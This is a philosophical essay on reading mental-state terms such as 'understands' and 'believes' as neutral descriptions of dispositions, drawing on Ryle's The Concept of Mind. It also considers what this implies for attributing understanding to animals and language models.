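# Mental-state terms as neutral descriptions of dispositions, and what follows for attributing understanding to animals and machines

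## What a mental-state term might commit us to

Mental-state terms are everyday words such as "believes", "wants", "intends" and "understands". People apply them to one another, often to dogs, and lately to chatbots. Philosophers disagree about what a speaker is committed to by using them. Many hold that "Tom believes the ice is thin" is a claim about something inside Tom, which a good enough science of the mind might find or fail to find. Others hold that the sentence describes what Tom is liable to do, say and think (keep off the pond, warn his sister, worry when the dog runs out), and leaves open what, if anything, underlies those dispositions.

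This neutral reading draws on *The Concept of Mind* (1949) by the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1900–1976). Ryle attacked a picture of the mind that he traced in part to Descartes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* describes it, a person is a body in space, subject to mechanical laws, somehow joined to a mind that is not in space, obeys no such laws and is directly known only to its owner. Few philosophers now defend a non-physical mind, but the philosopher Toon observes that many have moved the mind into the brain and kept the rest of the picture. They still assume an inner world, now a material one, that contains our beliefs and desires. The question is whether ordinary talk about minds depends on there being such a world.

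### "She understands the proof"

*Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) discusses the theorem that if two numbers are each a sum of two whole-number squares, so is their product. The proof is school algebra. If the numbers are a² + b² and c² + d², then multiplying them out, subtracting 2abcd and adding it back, and regrouping gives (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Suppose a tutor says that a student understands the proof that the product of two sums of two squares is itself a sum of two squares. We then expect her to be able to restate the argument without the page in front of her, apply it to particular numbers, and find the mistakes in a faulty version. For example, given that 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², she can use the formula to write 65 as 4² + 7². She can also see what is wrong when a classmate writes that a²c² + b²d² equals (ac − bd)² and that a²d² + b²c² equals (ad + bc)², then adds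 the two equations. His conclusion is correct, but only because each equation is off by 2abcd in opposite directions and the errors cancel. Someone who has only memorised the last line of the proof will miss them.

Checking steps is not the whole of it. Avigad notes that mathematicians can verify a proof line by line and still feel that they do not fully understand it. He quotes the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that almost everyone also wants to know why the steps come in one order rather than another. Hamami and Morris (2024), in *Understanding in mathematics*, put a related idea at the centre of their account: to understand a proof is to reconstruct the plan behind it. So the student should also be able to explain why anyone would think of subtracting 2abcd and adding it back. (It turns four loose terms into two perfect squares.)

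A *disposition* is a property of being liable to do certain things in certain circumstances. Glass is liable to break when struck, even if nothing ever strikes it. Brittleness shows itself in more or less one way, but understanding a proof can show itself in dozens, and the list has no natural end. Hardly any item on it is indispensable, since someone might understand the proof and still freeze at the blackboard. Philosophers call a disposition with no single characteristic manifestation *multi-track*.

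Understanding is also about something, namely the proof, just as Tom's belief is about the ice. Philosophers call states that are about something, such as beliefs and desires, *intentional states*. The term covers far more than intentions.

Views differ on which dispositions matter. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper partly about whether AI agents can have beliefs and desires, distinguishes dispositions to behave, to enter other mental states, and to have conscious experiences. *Wide dispositionalism* counts all three, while *narrow dispositionalism* counts only the first two. In the student's case, the narrow view covers what she would write, say and conclude. A wide view might add the slight feeling of insight she has when she sees that the four terms form two squares.

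### What would make the sentence true

*Non-reductive realists* hold that the sentence is true because the student is in a real mental state that no description of her brain, inner organisation or behaviour could define or replace. The best known are Cartesian dualists, who think the state belongs to an immaterial mind. Others do without an immaterial mind and hold that the brain has both physical properties and irreducibly mental ones.

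*Reductive realists* hold that the state exists but is nothing beyond what it reduces to. Physicists identified light with a form of electromagnetic radiation, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* notes, no one concluded that light does not exist. Reductive realists disagree about what understanding reduces to. Identity theorists say that each type of mental state is a type of neural state. *Functionalists* say that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) compares this to the way anything that traps or kills mice counts as a mousetrap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines the role as a set of causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. On a simple version, pain is the state that injury tends to cause, that produces a belief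 that something is wrong with the body and a desire for the pain to stop, and that leads to wincing unless some stronger desire intervenes. The student's understanding would be an inner state that studying the proof tends to cause, and that combines with her other states, such as a wish to pass and a belief that the examiner likes detail, to produce the right lines on the paper.

*Analytical behaviourists* try to do without the inner state by holding that statements about minds translate, with no loss of meaning, into statements about actual and possible behaviour. "Amelia is thirsty" would mean something like "if someone offers Amelia water, she will tend to drink it". The standard objection is that these translations can't get rid of mental states. Gene, an example in the same encyclopedia entry, believes that it is going to rain but takes no umbrella, because he enjoys singing in the rain.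 A translation that allows for Gene has to mention what he enjoys, which is another mental state.

*Antirealists* about minds think there are no mental states of the kind that ordinary talk suggests. An *eliminativist* says "She understands the proof" is false in the way that "A demon possesses her" is false. People once explained strange behaviour by demons, but later theories of mental disorder included nothing like a demon, so we concluded there were none. Churchland, in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), expected a completed neuroscience to displace beliefs and desires in the same way. An eliminativist can accept that the student fills the board with correct algebra while denying that a state of understanding explains it.

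A *fictionalist* keeps using mental-state terms without claiming that sentences containing them are literally true. "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is the right answer in a quiz, although Holmes never existed. Similarly, we may say "She understands the proof" to make sense of her and to decide whom to ask for help, without supposing that she is in any state the words describe.

### Three strengths of neutrality

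*Ontological neutrality* is the claim that a mental-state ascription leaves open what exists. People mean different things by this, and it is easy to argue for a weak version and then treat a stronger one as established.

Suppose surgeons open the student's skull and find silicon. Someone who is *neutral about substance* has no reason to take the sentence back, because on this view it never implied anything about whether soul, brain or silicon does the understanding. Functionalists are neutral in this sense. Philosophers call a description of a causal role "topic-neutral" because it places no logical restriction on what fills the role. So functionalism is officially neutral between materialism and dualism, although most functionalists expect that only physical states can fill the roles.

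Suppose next that the surprise is about organisation. One system in her head produces what she says about the proof, another produces what she does with it at the blackboard, and no single state lies behind both. The philosopher Stephen Stich imagined a mind divided in this way, and Owens (2014), in *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, treats the possibility as important. Someone who is *neutral about basis* can still accept the sentence, since it leaves open what inner arrangement, if any, produces her conduct. A functionalist may well have to reject it. Owens compares the functionalist to a person who explains how an unfamiliar car works by its cylinder heads and fan belts. This person has left open what the parts are made of, but can still be wrong about the car, because it may have some other sort of engine.

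To be *neutral about fact-stating* is to leave open even whether the sentence reports a state of the student. Perhaps it only licenses inferences, for example that she will cope with next week's exercises or that she could stand in for the tutor. Ryle called such a sentence an *inference ticket*. If the sentence is one, it may be a mistake to ask which state of hers it describes.

The stronger of these claims imply the weaker ones, but not vice versa. If the sentence may report no state at all, it can't specify the inner arrangement behind one, and if it specifies nothing about what produces her conduct, it doesn't specify the material either. But a functionalist can treat the silicon as irrelevant and still require the right inner organisation. An analytical behaviourist can treat both discoveries as irrelevant and still hold that the sentence states a fact about what she would do.

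How the positions on minds line up with all this depends on whether one takes them as claims about what exists or as claims about what our words mean. Alston, in *Dispositions and Occurrences*, complained that the usual discussions conflate the analysis of mental terms with the nature of mental states. Once we separate the two, the compatibilities look like this:

| Position | Neutral about substance | Neutral about basis | Neutral about fact-stating |
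|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reductive realism, as a claim about what exists | compatible | compatible | compatible |
| "Understands" means a state of an immaterial soul | incompatible | incompatible | incompatible |
| Reductive realism, as a claim about what exists | compatible | compatible | compatible |
| Functionalism, as an account of what the words mean | compatible | incompatible | incompatible |
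| Analytical behaviourism | compatible | compatible | incompatible |
| Eliminativism | compatible | incompatible | incompatible |
| Fictionalism | compatible | compatible | compatible |

Realists of either kind can believe in states of understanding and still think that the tutor's remark doesn't commit him to them. They just can't cite the remark as a report of such states. Fictionalists can accept every strength because they distinguish what a sentence literally depicts from what a speaker commits to by using it.

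Eliminativism depends on the claim that ordinary talk about the mind commits us to inner states that turn out not to exist. If ordinary talk never carried that commitment, neuroscience has nothing to refute. Owens therefore suggests that a dispositional reading may be the last line of defence against eliminativism. An eliminativist will answer that ordinary talk plainly does carry the commitment.

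### What the word means and how we can tell

Behaviour can be excellent evidence for a mental state that does not consist in behaviour, just as a high thermometer reading is excellent evidence of a fever but is not the fever itself. If someone doubts that a student understands a proof, nearly everyone in this debate will defend the claim by pointing to what she says and does. Their agreement about the evidence does not settle what it means to say that she understands it.

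Functionalist and neutral readings of mental-state terms differ over what to infer from behaviour. With functionalism, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), the problem of other minds became an exercise in inferring from behaviour to its inner causes. Someone who reads the terms neutrally infers further behaviour instead, such as how a student will do in next month's exam, given their work at the blackboard this afternoon.

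Most ordinary doubts about whether someone understands do not distinguish the functionalist reading from the neutral one. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) describe a student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but performs at chance on everyone else's. The tutor starts to wonder whether she has memorised the answers. Both readings support the tutor's doubt. A functionalist will say that an inner grasp of arithmetic no longer best explains her scores, and a neutral reader will say that she lacks the range of abilities the word implies. To separate the readings, we need a case where the behaviour is complete but the internal workings are unexpected, or where the state seems to be present but the behaviour never appears.

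### Why it matters for animals and machines

We can leave the dispute unsettled when we describe human beings, because someone who behaves like the student nearly always has the usual sort of brain and, so far as anyone can tell, the usual sort of inner life. This is harder with apes, which have brains much like ours but don't speak. It is also harder with large language models, which are neural networks that engineers train to predict text and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. These models can converse but otherwise have very little in common with us.

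On the neutral reading, whether a system understands a proof depends only on whether it shows the right range of behaviour. It understands the proof if it can restate it, apply it, catch the two cancelling errors and explain the role of 2abcd, and can keep doing so when the questions change. Avigad proposes a similar research programme, which would study mathematical abilities independently of what implements them, whether students, symbolic algorithms or neural networks.

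On the other views, the conduct is not enough for understanding. An identity theorist will look for the same type of neural state, which seems to rule out any creature whose brain is unlike ours. Functionalists have long called this chauvinism. A functionalist will look for inner states with the right causal roles. A non-reductive realist can treat the conduct as evidence, but it is hard to say what would count as finding the state itself. A wide dispositionalist requires conscious experience as well as the conduct. An eliminativist will say that neither the machine nor the student understands the proof.

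The familiar objection that a language model is only predicting the next word concerns the basis of its conduct. On the neutral reading, this counts against ascribing a mental state only if it gives us reason to expect gaps in the conduct. Grzankowski and colleagues, who do not rely on the neutral reading, reply that such an explanation makes a mental one superfluous only if the two compete, and that an account of someone's neurons does not obviously compete with an account of her beliefs. They think we may ascribe "metaphysically undemanding" states such as belief to language models, but urge more caution about consciousness. An undemanding account is not necessarily a neutral one. Their example, Jerry Fodor's account of belief, is neutral only about substance, since it requires an internal state with the right content and causal powers.

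Someone who reads mental-state terms neutrally has to say which range of dispositions a term covers, and this is hard. Grzankowski and colleagues raise the difficulty for belief and call it the specificity problem. People typically feel bad when evidence contradicts what they believe. If we count that discomfort as part of believing, a system without it has no beliefs. If we leave out everything of that kind, a chess computer may have beliefs. The student's case raises the same problem, since we would have to decide whether a program understands the flawless proofs it writes if it cannot tell when it has lost track of one. More testing won't settle this, because the question is what "understands" covers.

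## The man who knows French: Ryle's account and the dispute over how to read it

Ryle thought we can use a mental-state term without a complete list of the dispositions behind it. His example was a man who knows French. Once we know this about John, we can infer that he understands what he reads in *Le Monde* and can manage a telephone call in French. We don't withdraw the claim that he knows French because he failed to respond to a French question while asleep, drunk or in a panic, or because he couldn't follow a highly technical treatise. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Ryle expects only that such a man will "cope pretty well with the majority of ordinary French-using and French-following tasks". He admitted that "knows French" is vague but thought this made it no less useful for most purposes.

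How much coping we expect depends on whom we are talking about. Tanney (2017), in *Volume Introduction*, credits her dog Solutré with a little French because he comes to "Viens ici!" and goes upstairs to bed at "Au lit!". Her husband could translate an article on monetary policy into English but could not draw the kind of conclusions from it that he would from an article on politics. Emmanuel Macron could expand on the same article, though perhaps not translate it into Russian. Anyone who has learned to use the word "knows" adjusts these expectations without consulting a rule.

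### Inference tickets and thin ice

Ryle compared sentences such as "John knows French" to scientific laws. A law entitles people to move from some facts to others, rather than reporting a particular event. For example, someone who knows that metals expand when heated can work out why a railway line buckled in July. Ryle called a law an inference ticket, and more exactly a season ticket, because its holder can use it repeatedly. "John knows French" does a similar job, although, unlike a law, it mentions a particular person. We can use it to predict that John will follow a French film without subtitles, to explain why he laughed before everyone else did, and to decide whom to send to the Lyon office.

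In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) argued that we are satisfied that a man believes the earth is round only if he infers, imagines, says and does a great many things. (He might expect a departing ship's hull to vanish before its masts, or see that he could reach Japan by flying either east or west.) Ryle objected to philosophers who suppose that the man must also judge inwardly, telling himself from time to time, with a feeling of confidence, that the earth is round. People seldom do this. If a man did it without the other things, we wouldn't be satisfied that he held the belief, and if he did the other things, we would be satisfied even if he never recited the sentence to himself.

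Ryle gives a fuller list of dispositions in his example of a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater tells himself and others that it is thin, agrees when they say so, objects when they deny it, and draws conclusions from it. He is also prone to skate warily, shudder, imagine possible disasters and warn other skaters. An onlooker could see him skating warily but not imagining a disaster. Because the list includes feelings as well as conduct, it is closer to wide dispositionalism than to narrow, although Ryle did not treat any single item as necessary.

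These are multi-track dispositions, which means that each can be exercised in very different ways. Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, cite Ryle's example of the clove hitch. A man exercises his knowledge of this knot when he ties it, imagines tying it, corrects a pupil, or works out which turn went wrong in a bad knot. Ryle's literary example was the heroine's pride in *Pride and Prejudice*. Jane Austen had to show what the heroine did, said, thought and felt in many situations, because pride of that kind doesn't make a person do any one thing.

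### The clown and the category mistake

Ryle thought that someone who accepts all this but still asks where the belief itself is, over and above the wary skating, the warnings and the pictured disasters, is making a *category mistake*. That is, they are treating something of one logical type as if it belonged to another. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries, museums and offices, and then asks where the University is. He takes the University to be another institution like those he has seen, when it is just the way they are all organised. A foreigner at his first cricket match sees who bowls, who bats and who keeps wicket, and asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit. But team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do their other jobs, and, as Ryle put it, "performing a task keenly is not performing two tasks".

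Ryle treats cleverness like team spirit, as a way of doing things rather than a separate activity. A clown who trips on purpose may fall exactly as a clumsy man does, but he does it after "much rehearsal" and "at the golden moment". The spectators applaud the skill of the fall they see, not a second, hidden performance in his head.

The clown's skill can't be a matter of how his limbs move on this one occasion, since the clumsy man's limbs moved in the same way. It has more to do with what else the clown can do, such as fall on cue tomorrow, adapt the fall to a smaller ring, or see what is wrong with an apprentice's. Ryle used the name *mongrel categoricals* for statements that describe something going on and also explain it by a disposition. When we say that a bird is migrating, the only thing going on may be that it is flying south. "Migrating" adds that this is what birds of its kind do,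 so a speaker who uses the word tells "not more stories, but a more pregnant story". "The soldier is obediently fixing his bayonet" is similar, except that it implies the soldier has learned some lessons, which "migrating" does not imply about the bird.

Ryle did not count every reliable performance as intelligent. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal does its tricks without a fault, but an intelligent agent must apply standards as well as meet them. He is ready to notice and correct his lapses, improve on his successes and learn from other people's examples. For the same reason, a child who can only recite his multiplication tables has barely begun to learn them. He should also be able to say how many toes six people have.

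Bäckström and Gustafsson take up a difficulty with this emphasis on learning. A prodigy who falls perfectly the first time he tries never learned to do it, yet nobody would say that he has no skill. They answer that, on Ryle's account, a skill is something about which it makes sense to ask "How did you learn that?", even if the answer is "I didn't have to". This accounts for the prodigy but helps less with borderline cases like the seal, because someone who admires the seal will think that the question makes sense there too.

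### The regress against the intellectualist legend

Ryle used the term *intellectualist legend* for the view that an act is intelligent only if the agent first considers some proposition about what to do and then acts on it. This view generalizes the natural reply that the clown's fall is clever because he thought about it first.

Ryle objected that considering a proposition is itself something people do well or badly. The clown may plan stupidly, or recall a good rule about timing that is irrelevant to tonight's audience. If a clever fall needs clever planning beforehand, then that planning needs clever planning of its own, and so on without end, and nobody could ever begin.

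The same trouble arises when the clown acts on his plan. A rule such as "fall when the children are looking" is general, so it can't cover every detail of a particular performance. He needs good sense to apply it. If that good sense consisted in knowing another rule, he would need more good sense to apply that one.

Jason Stanley, whose book *Know How* (2011) defends intellectualism, replies that knowing a truth can guide a person's action without her first reciting it to herself. Someone who turns a doorknob automatically may still be acting on her knowledge that turning it opens the door. Tanney presents an answer from Will Small, another interpreter of Ryle. The person probably knows several ways to open the door, only some of them sensible at that moment, and she can carry out the one she chooses well or badly. Knowing that turning the knob opens the door doesn't account for the intelligence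 of her choice or execution.

Another way to stop the regress is to deny that the inner steps have to be intelligent. Perhaps the clown's fall depends on many operations in his brain, each too simple to be called clever or stupid. Ryle's argument does not rule this out. Bäckström and Gustafsson reply on his behalf that if automatic mechanisms do the work, we are no longer entitled to assess the act as intelligent. It is hard to see why, if we judge the fall by how the clown performs it and not by what came before. The regress does show that we can call a performance intelligent without supposing that the performer theorised about it first, but it leaves open what his brain was doing.

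### Testing whether someone has understood

Ryle applied the same approach to understanding an argument. He thought that if a student felt a click of comprehension as she read, but then found she could not paraphrase, illustrate, expand or recast the argument, she would withdraw her claim to have understood it. She would also allow that another student had understood it if he could answer every examination question about it but reported no click.

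Testing is possible even though the list is open-ended. One right answer isn't enough to show that a boy can do long division, but Ryle thought that twenty would be, provided that the problems were well varied and new to him. A teacher who watches the boy's working will be satisfied sooner, and sooner still if the boy can describe and justify his steps.

The working is something the boy does, so a neutral reader can consider it along with the answers. It reduces the likelihood that he has memorised the answers.

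### The behaviourist reading

Many philosophers have read Ryle's account as analytical behaviourism, and some passages encourage that reading. *Reinterpreting Ryle* (Park 1994) rejects the label but quotes Ryle's remark that "my mind" is "my ability and proneness to do certain sorts of things". Near the end of *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle predicted that readers would stigmatise the book as behaviourist, and said that this would do no harm.

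Stanley's version is the bluntest. Bäckström and Gustafsson quote him as holding that Ryle identified each mental capacity with "a very lengthy and complex disjunction of purely physical behavioral dispositions". On this reading, "John knows French" differs from "This sugar lump is soluble" mainly in that it takes much longer to spell out.

U. T. Place, a philosopher and psychologist who was one of the first identity theorists about consciousness, read Ryle more sympathetically. In *Ryle's Behaviorism*, Place (1999) distinguishes American behaviorism, a programme for making psychology an objective science, from what he calls "OUR-behaviourism", after the British spelling, which is a view about everyday language. He derives the British view from two assumptions that he thinks philosophers of the time took for granted. The first is that language exists mainly so that people can tell one another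 about their shared surroundings, and the second is that children learn basic words when someone shows them instances. Since no one could teach a child the word "believes" by showing her a private experience, Place concludes that the main job of our psychological words must be to describe and account for what people publicly say and do.

That conclusion is much weaker than the one Stanley attributes to Ryle. A word can be used to account for public conduct even if nobody can translate it into descriptions of bodily movement. But Place does credit Ryle with a conditional analysis of dispositions, in which the if-clause gives the circumstances and the main clause gives what happens in them. He also explains why Ryle would class understanding with dispositions rather than activities. We can say that Jane was swimming all afternoon, but not that she was understanding a word all afternoon, although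 she may have understood it since yesterday.

### Why the translation fails

If Ryle was trying to translate "Tom believes the ice is thin" into conditionals about Tom's behaviour, he was bound to fail. One reason is that such conditionals have exceptions, and we could never list them all. For example, Tom will keep off the pond if he is standing beside it, unless a child has fallen in, a bull is chasing him, or he has brought a boat.

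Worse, the conditionals have to mention other mental states, as Gene and his umbrella showed. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both pressed this objection in the 1950s, and it leads into a circle. Suppose that we start with the simplest translation of "Tom believes the ice is thin":

- If Tom is beside the pond, he keeps off it.

This fails if Tom has a bet on and would like a soaking. So we have to bring in what he wants:

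- If Tom is beside the pond and wants to stay dry, he keeps off it.

Now we need a translation of "Tom wants to stay dry", and the obvious one is that he avoids any place that he believes will get him wet. When we put this into the translation of his belief, we get:

- If Tom is beside the pond, and if he avoids any place that he believes will get him wet, he keeps off the pond.

We set out to replace the word "believes", and it has come back.

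More behaviour won't settle what Tom believes, because what people do depends on their beliefs and desires together. If Tom wants a soaking and believes that the ice is solid, he will also stay on the bank, since walking on solid ice won't get him wet. We could ask him what he believes, but we can rely on his answer only if he wants to be honest and has understood the question.

Functionalists get out of the circle by defining beliefs and desires together, but they pay for it with their neutrality about basis.

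The objection defeats analytical behaviourism, but not the weaker claim that the sentence about Tom licenses us to expect certain things of him, given whatever else we know. That other knowledge can include what Tom wants.

### The case that Ryle offered no translation

Tanney thinks Ryle's examples are reminders of how we use mental words. Ryle used them to test philosophical theories, on the principle that a theory is wrong if it makes our ordinary use of "knows" or "believes" impossible. For this purpose, his list of examples didn't need to be complete or free of mental words.

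Ryle did not try to keep mental activities out of his account. What would satisfy "Jones believes the earth is round" includes inferring and imagining, and a man may imagine something while sitting still. Ryle also called the exercises of intelligence "indefinitely heterogeneous", and *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012) takes this to rule out analysing them as any series of conditionals, finite or infinite. Bäckström and Gustafsson see no problem with the circle in his account of skill, which explains skill by learning, and learning by judgement and skill. They think he wanted to show how these concepts depend on one another, not to build them out of simpler ones.

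Ryle accepted that some of mental life is hidden from view, since people dream, hum tunes in their heads and talk silently to themselves. He said that thinking in imagined words keeps our thoughts secret, but that we can end this secrecy by speaking up. He objected to treating all mental life as if it were like this. In her commentary in the 2009 edition of *The Concept of Mind*, Tanney concedes that many readers think he played down such episodes too much, and that he later came to think so himself. Much of his later work concerned the figure in Rodin's sculpture *The Thinker*, who may be thinking hard while doing nothing a bystander could observe.

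In a later essay Ryle described a quarrel between people who insist on "Nothing but…" and people who insist on "Something else as Well…". A behaviourist might say that paying a bill is nothing but scribbling on a cheque, and a Cartesian that it is scribbling plus an inner act of intending to pay. Ryle rejected both answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his view, behaviourists are right that we have public ways to settle most disputes about what someone wants or believes, but they take too narrow a view of what is public. We can see a man pay a bill just as we can see his hand move. Cartesians are right that two creatures who behave alike, on a narrow description of behaviour, may differ in important ways, but wrong to attribute the difference to a hidden cause.

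Bäckström and Gustafsson also point out that Stanley misquoted Ryle. Ryle wrote that "this point" is commonly expressed by saying that someone who acts intelligently is thinking what he is doing. He was referring to the distinction he had drawn in the previous paragraph between the clock and the seal, which merely meet standards, and the person who applies them. Stanley replaces "this point" with "the intellectualist point", in square brackets, which makes it look as though Ryle was attacking the ordinary idea that intelligent people think what they are doing. Ryle accepted that idea, but objected to philosophers who take it to mean that the thinking is a separate act that comes first.

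Tanney and her allies have the stronger argument on whether Ryle translated mental terms into behavioural ones, and Stanley's reading is hard to defend. Place's reading is harder to dismiss, because the passages about silent thinking are consistent with the claim that we use words such as "believes" mainly to account for what people publicly say and do. Part of the remaining disagreement is therefore over whether to call that claim behaviourism.

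### Did Ryle deny that there are mental states?

Even readers who agree that Ryle was a behaviourist have disagreed about whether he reduced the mind to behaviour or abolished it. Park collects examples of both readings. The Australian philosopher D. M. Armstrong read him as saying that anger is aggressive behaviour and thought is speaking and writing. Dickinson Miller, an early reviewer, accused him of "denying that we exist". The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin thought Ryle had persuaded himself that private mental episodes do not occur.

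Park finds the same reasoning behind all of these readings: minds are immaterial, material, or nonexistent, and Ryle rejected immaterial minds, so he must have held one of the other two views. This follows only if he was trying to say what exists, and he said that he wasn't. Ryle said at the start of the book that he aimed to "rectify the logical geography" of what we already know about minds, not to give new information about them.

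There is still a case for reading Ryle as an eliminativist or a fictionalist. He called the Cartesian view a myth and, with what he admitted was deliberate abusiveness, "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine". He repeatedly denied that mental terms stand for states, events or processes, and wrote that "to possess a dispositional property is not to be in a particular state". If "believes" doesn't stand for a state, it begins to look like "Sherlock Holmes", a name that refers to nothing real.

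Ryle foresaw that readers would accuse him of denying well-known facts about mental life and treat his protests as a subterfuge. He explained that a myth presents facts of one category in language appropriate to another, so to explode it is "not to deny the facts but to re-allocate them". He said he was not denying that mental processes occur: "Doing long division is a mental process and so is making a joke." Tanney adds that anxiety, depression and pain are mental states in the ordinary sense, and that Ryle did not object to calling them that.

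These replies also separate Ryle from the fictionalist, who holds that "John knows French", taken literally, depicts an inner state. Ryle thought that the sentence never depicted one, and that the myth was a story philosophers tell about it. When John reads his newspaper and chats to the waiter, the sentence is true without any pretence on our part.

Park calls Ryle an "ontological agnostic". The label fits Ryle's disclaimer about new information but not his treatment of dualism. An agnostic about God thinks there may be one, but Ryle rejected the question of whether minds exist as well as bodies. He thought it absurd to answer that both exist, as if they were two entries on one list, and equally absurd to answer that only bodies do.

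### Can a sentence be true and report no state?

The text supports neutrality about substance, since we can find out that John knows French without finding out what he is made of. But Ryle didn't think we could apply mental words to just anything. Bäckström and Gustafsson point out that he was mainly interested in dispositional terms that suit only human beings, and they say it would be absurd, rather than false, to call a stone or a cat a great cook. If this restricts the terms to our species, it counts against Tanney's example of the dog. More plausibly, the limit comes from the range of things a creature can do. The clock and the seal fell short because they don't correct themselves, not because of what they are made of.

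Neutrality about basis also has good support. Ryle argued that if mental verbs named episodes hidden from everyone but their owner, no one could ever be sure that their comments about another person's mind were true. Yet people make such comments every day, mostly get them right, and know how to correct them when they don't. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* extends the argument to brains. Most of us know nothing about one another's neurons, so if our claims about minds were really claims about neurons, our success would be equally puzzling. Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, compares minds to bank balances. A customer can understand what it is to have £200 in the bank without knowing how the bank keeps its records. Dennett grants that the comparison seems to leave something out, because we seem to know our own minds from the inside.

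A critic can answer that people could pick out water long before anyone knew any chemistry, and that what they were picking out was H₂O all along. In the same way, "knows French" might name a state of the brain that its users know nothing about. Tanney considers this reply and says that it assumes what Ryle was challenging, namely that mental words are names for things whose nature science can investigate. That doesn't settle the matter for anyone who finds the assumption natural. Our everyday success shows that we don't have to know the basis of John's French in order to say that he knows it. It doesn't show that there is no basis for the word to name. (Ryle had a separate argument that the demand for hidden "rails" under our inferences would never end, while Armstrong and C. B. Martin held that dispositions need more underneath them than he allowed.)

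Ryle wavers on whether dispositional statements state facts. He mocked the "superstition that all true indicative sentences either describe existents or report occurrences", so he evidently thought that a sentence could be true without doing either. His model was laws, which he said we call true or false even though they don't state truths of the same type as the facts to which they apply. EBSCO's *The Concept of Mind by Gilbert Ryle*, a short summary, takes him to mean that statements with words such as "know" and "believe" do not assert matters of fact at all. On this reading, saying that a sleeping man knows French does not add a further fact about him to the facts that he has grey eyes and is wearing a blue suit. Tanney's encyclopedia entry is more cautious, and says that the role of such a sentence is not, "or not primarily", to describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes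 to Gilbert Ryle* acknowledge that he is difficult to place in the debate between realists and their opponents.

A sentence can be true of someone without reporting an inner state. "John may vote on Thursday" licenses the clerk to hand John a ballot paper. It doesn't describe anything inside him, but it still states a fact about him, because his fifteen-year-old neighbour may not vote. Similarly, if the inference ticket "knows French" is good for John but not for his neighbour, the two of them differ in some way, if only in what each would do with a copy of *Le Monde*.

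The use of "John knows French" in conditionals leads to the same result. Someone who says "If John knows French, he can read the menu" issues no ticket for John, since she hasn't said that he knows French. But if we then learn that he does, we can conclude that he can read the menu. We couldn't conclude this if "John knows French" meant one thing after "if" and another on its own. So the words must express something true or false even when nobody is using them to license an inference. Geach later made this a general objection to theories on which some apparently descriptive sentences don't describe.

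We can make Ryle consistent if we take "state" and "report" narrowly. On this reading, "John knows French" doesn't report anything happening in John now, or any condition beyond what he is liable to do. It is still true or false of him, so it states a fact in the same weak sense as "John is allowed to vote". This is enough for Ryle's case against the ghost in the machine. A neutral reader leaves open whether the sentence also reports an inner state, but Ryle usually denied that it does.

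## The brittle glass and the wire that changes when touched: whether a disposition needs something underneath

Ryle thought that "John knows French" works in much the same way as "This glass is brittle". Glass is the easier case to argue about, since nobody is tempted to put a ghost in a window pane. The obvious way to say what brittleness is without mentioning molecules is the *simple conditional analysis*:

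> x is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if x would do M were C to obtain.

A pane is brittle, then, if and only if it would break if struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ryle, Carnap, Goodman and Quine among those who held that a statement about a disposition entails a conditional of roughly this kind. Someone who accepts the whole analysis can call a pane brittle and leave questions about its structure to physicists.

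### Two panes that nobody strikes

Suppose that one pane of glass is brittle and another isn't, and the owner melts both down before anyone strikes either. On the conditional analysis, the panes differed only in that the brittle one would have broken if struck. Armstrong objected that there must also have been some actual difference between them that made this true. He said that the difference was in the molecular structure of the glass, and he identified the pane's brittleness with that structure.

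Geach had made a similar complaint about magnets. In a passage Place quotes, he imagines someone telling a physicist not to look for any actual difference between magnetised and unmagnetised iron, because it is enough that certain if-then statements are true of one and not the other. Geach thought the physicist "would be merely impatient".

Ryle objected to the idea that our inferences need hidden "rails" beneath them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed out that we often know that a wire conducts electricity, or that sugar is soluble, without having found anything hidden. If we did find something, he thought, its only use would be to entitle us to predictions we already make. We also infer the hidden thing's existence from the success of those predictions. If inferences need rails, then this inference needs them too, and so on without end.

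This is a good answer to someone who says that we may not call a pane brittle until we have examined its molecules. A glazier who has never heard of molecules is right to wrap the brittle pane and not the other. But Armstrong was asking how the panes differ, not what entitles the glazier to his opinion. His question would have an answer even if nobody ever made an inference about either pane. Ryle also underrated how useful it is to find that answer. A chemist who knows why one pane is brittle may be able to predict whether a new kind of glass will be, before anyone breaks a piece of it.

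Armstrong's own view also faces a regress. Suppose the panes differ in the strength of their molecular bonds. A bond's strength looks like another disposition, to hold when something pulls on it, so we can ask what makes two bonds differ. If we keep asking, we may reach something like the charge of an electron, a standard example of a disposition with no structure beneath it. A charged particle differs now from an uncharged one, but the difference may just be the charge. So Armstrong is right that the panes must differ now, but it doesn't follow that every disposition rests on something that isn't a disposition.

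Several philosophers have held that dispositions can be real without a separate basis. Ryle's Oxford colleague Henry Price wrote that nothing requires every disposition to have a categorical basis, and that some mental dispositions may be "ultimate". Ryle never published this view, but C. B. Martin told Place that Ryle had accepted it in conversation. Martin thought that every property has a qualitative side and a dispositional side, and that neither can be reduced to the other. Place thought that a disposition is a present state of the thing, distinct from the structure that causes it. His example was an engine's horsepower, which differs from its cylinders.

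Geach answered Price that scientists always look for a difference and keep finding one, though he said this could all be luck, like a gambler's winning streak. Their record is a strong reason to expect a basis for brittleness, or for a knowledge of French, but a weak reason to expect one for whatever physics finds at the most fundamental level. This reason depends on the record of science and can't be derived from the meaning of the word "brittle".

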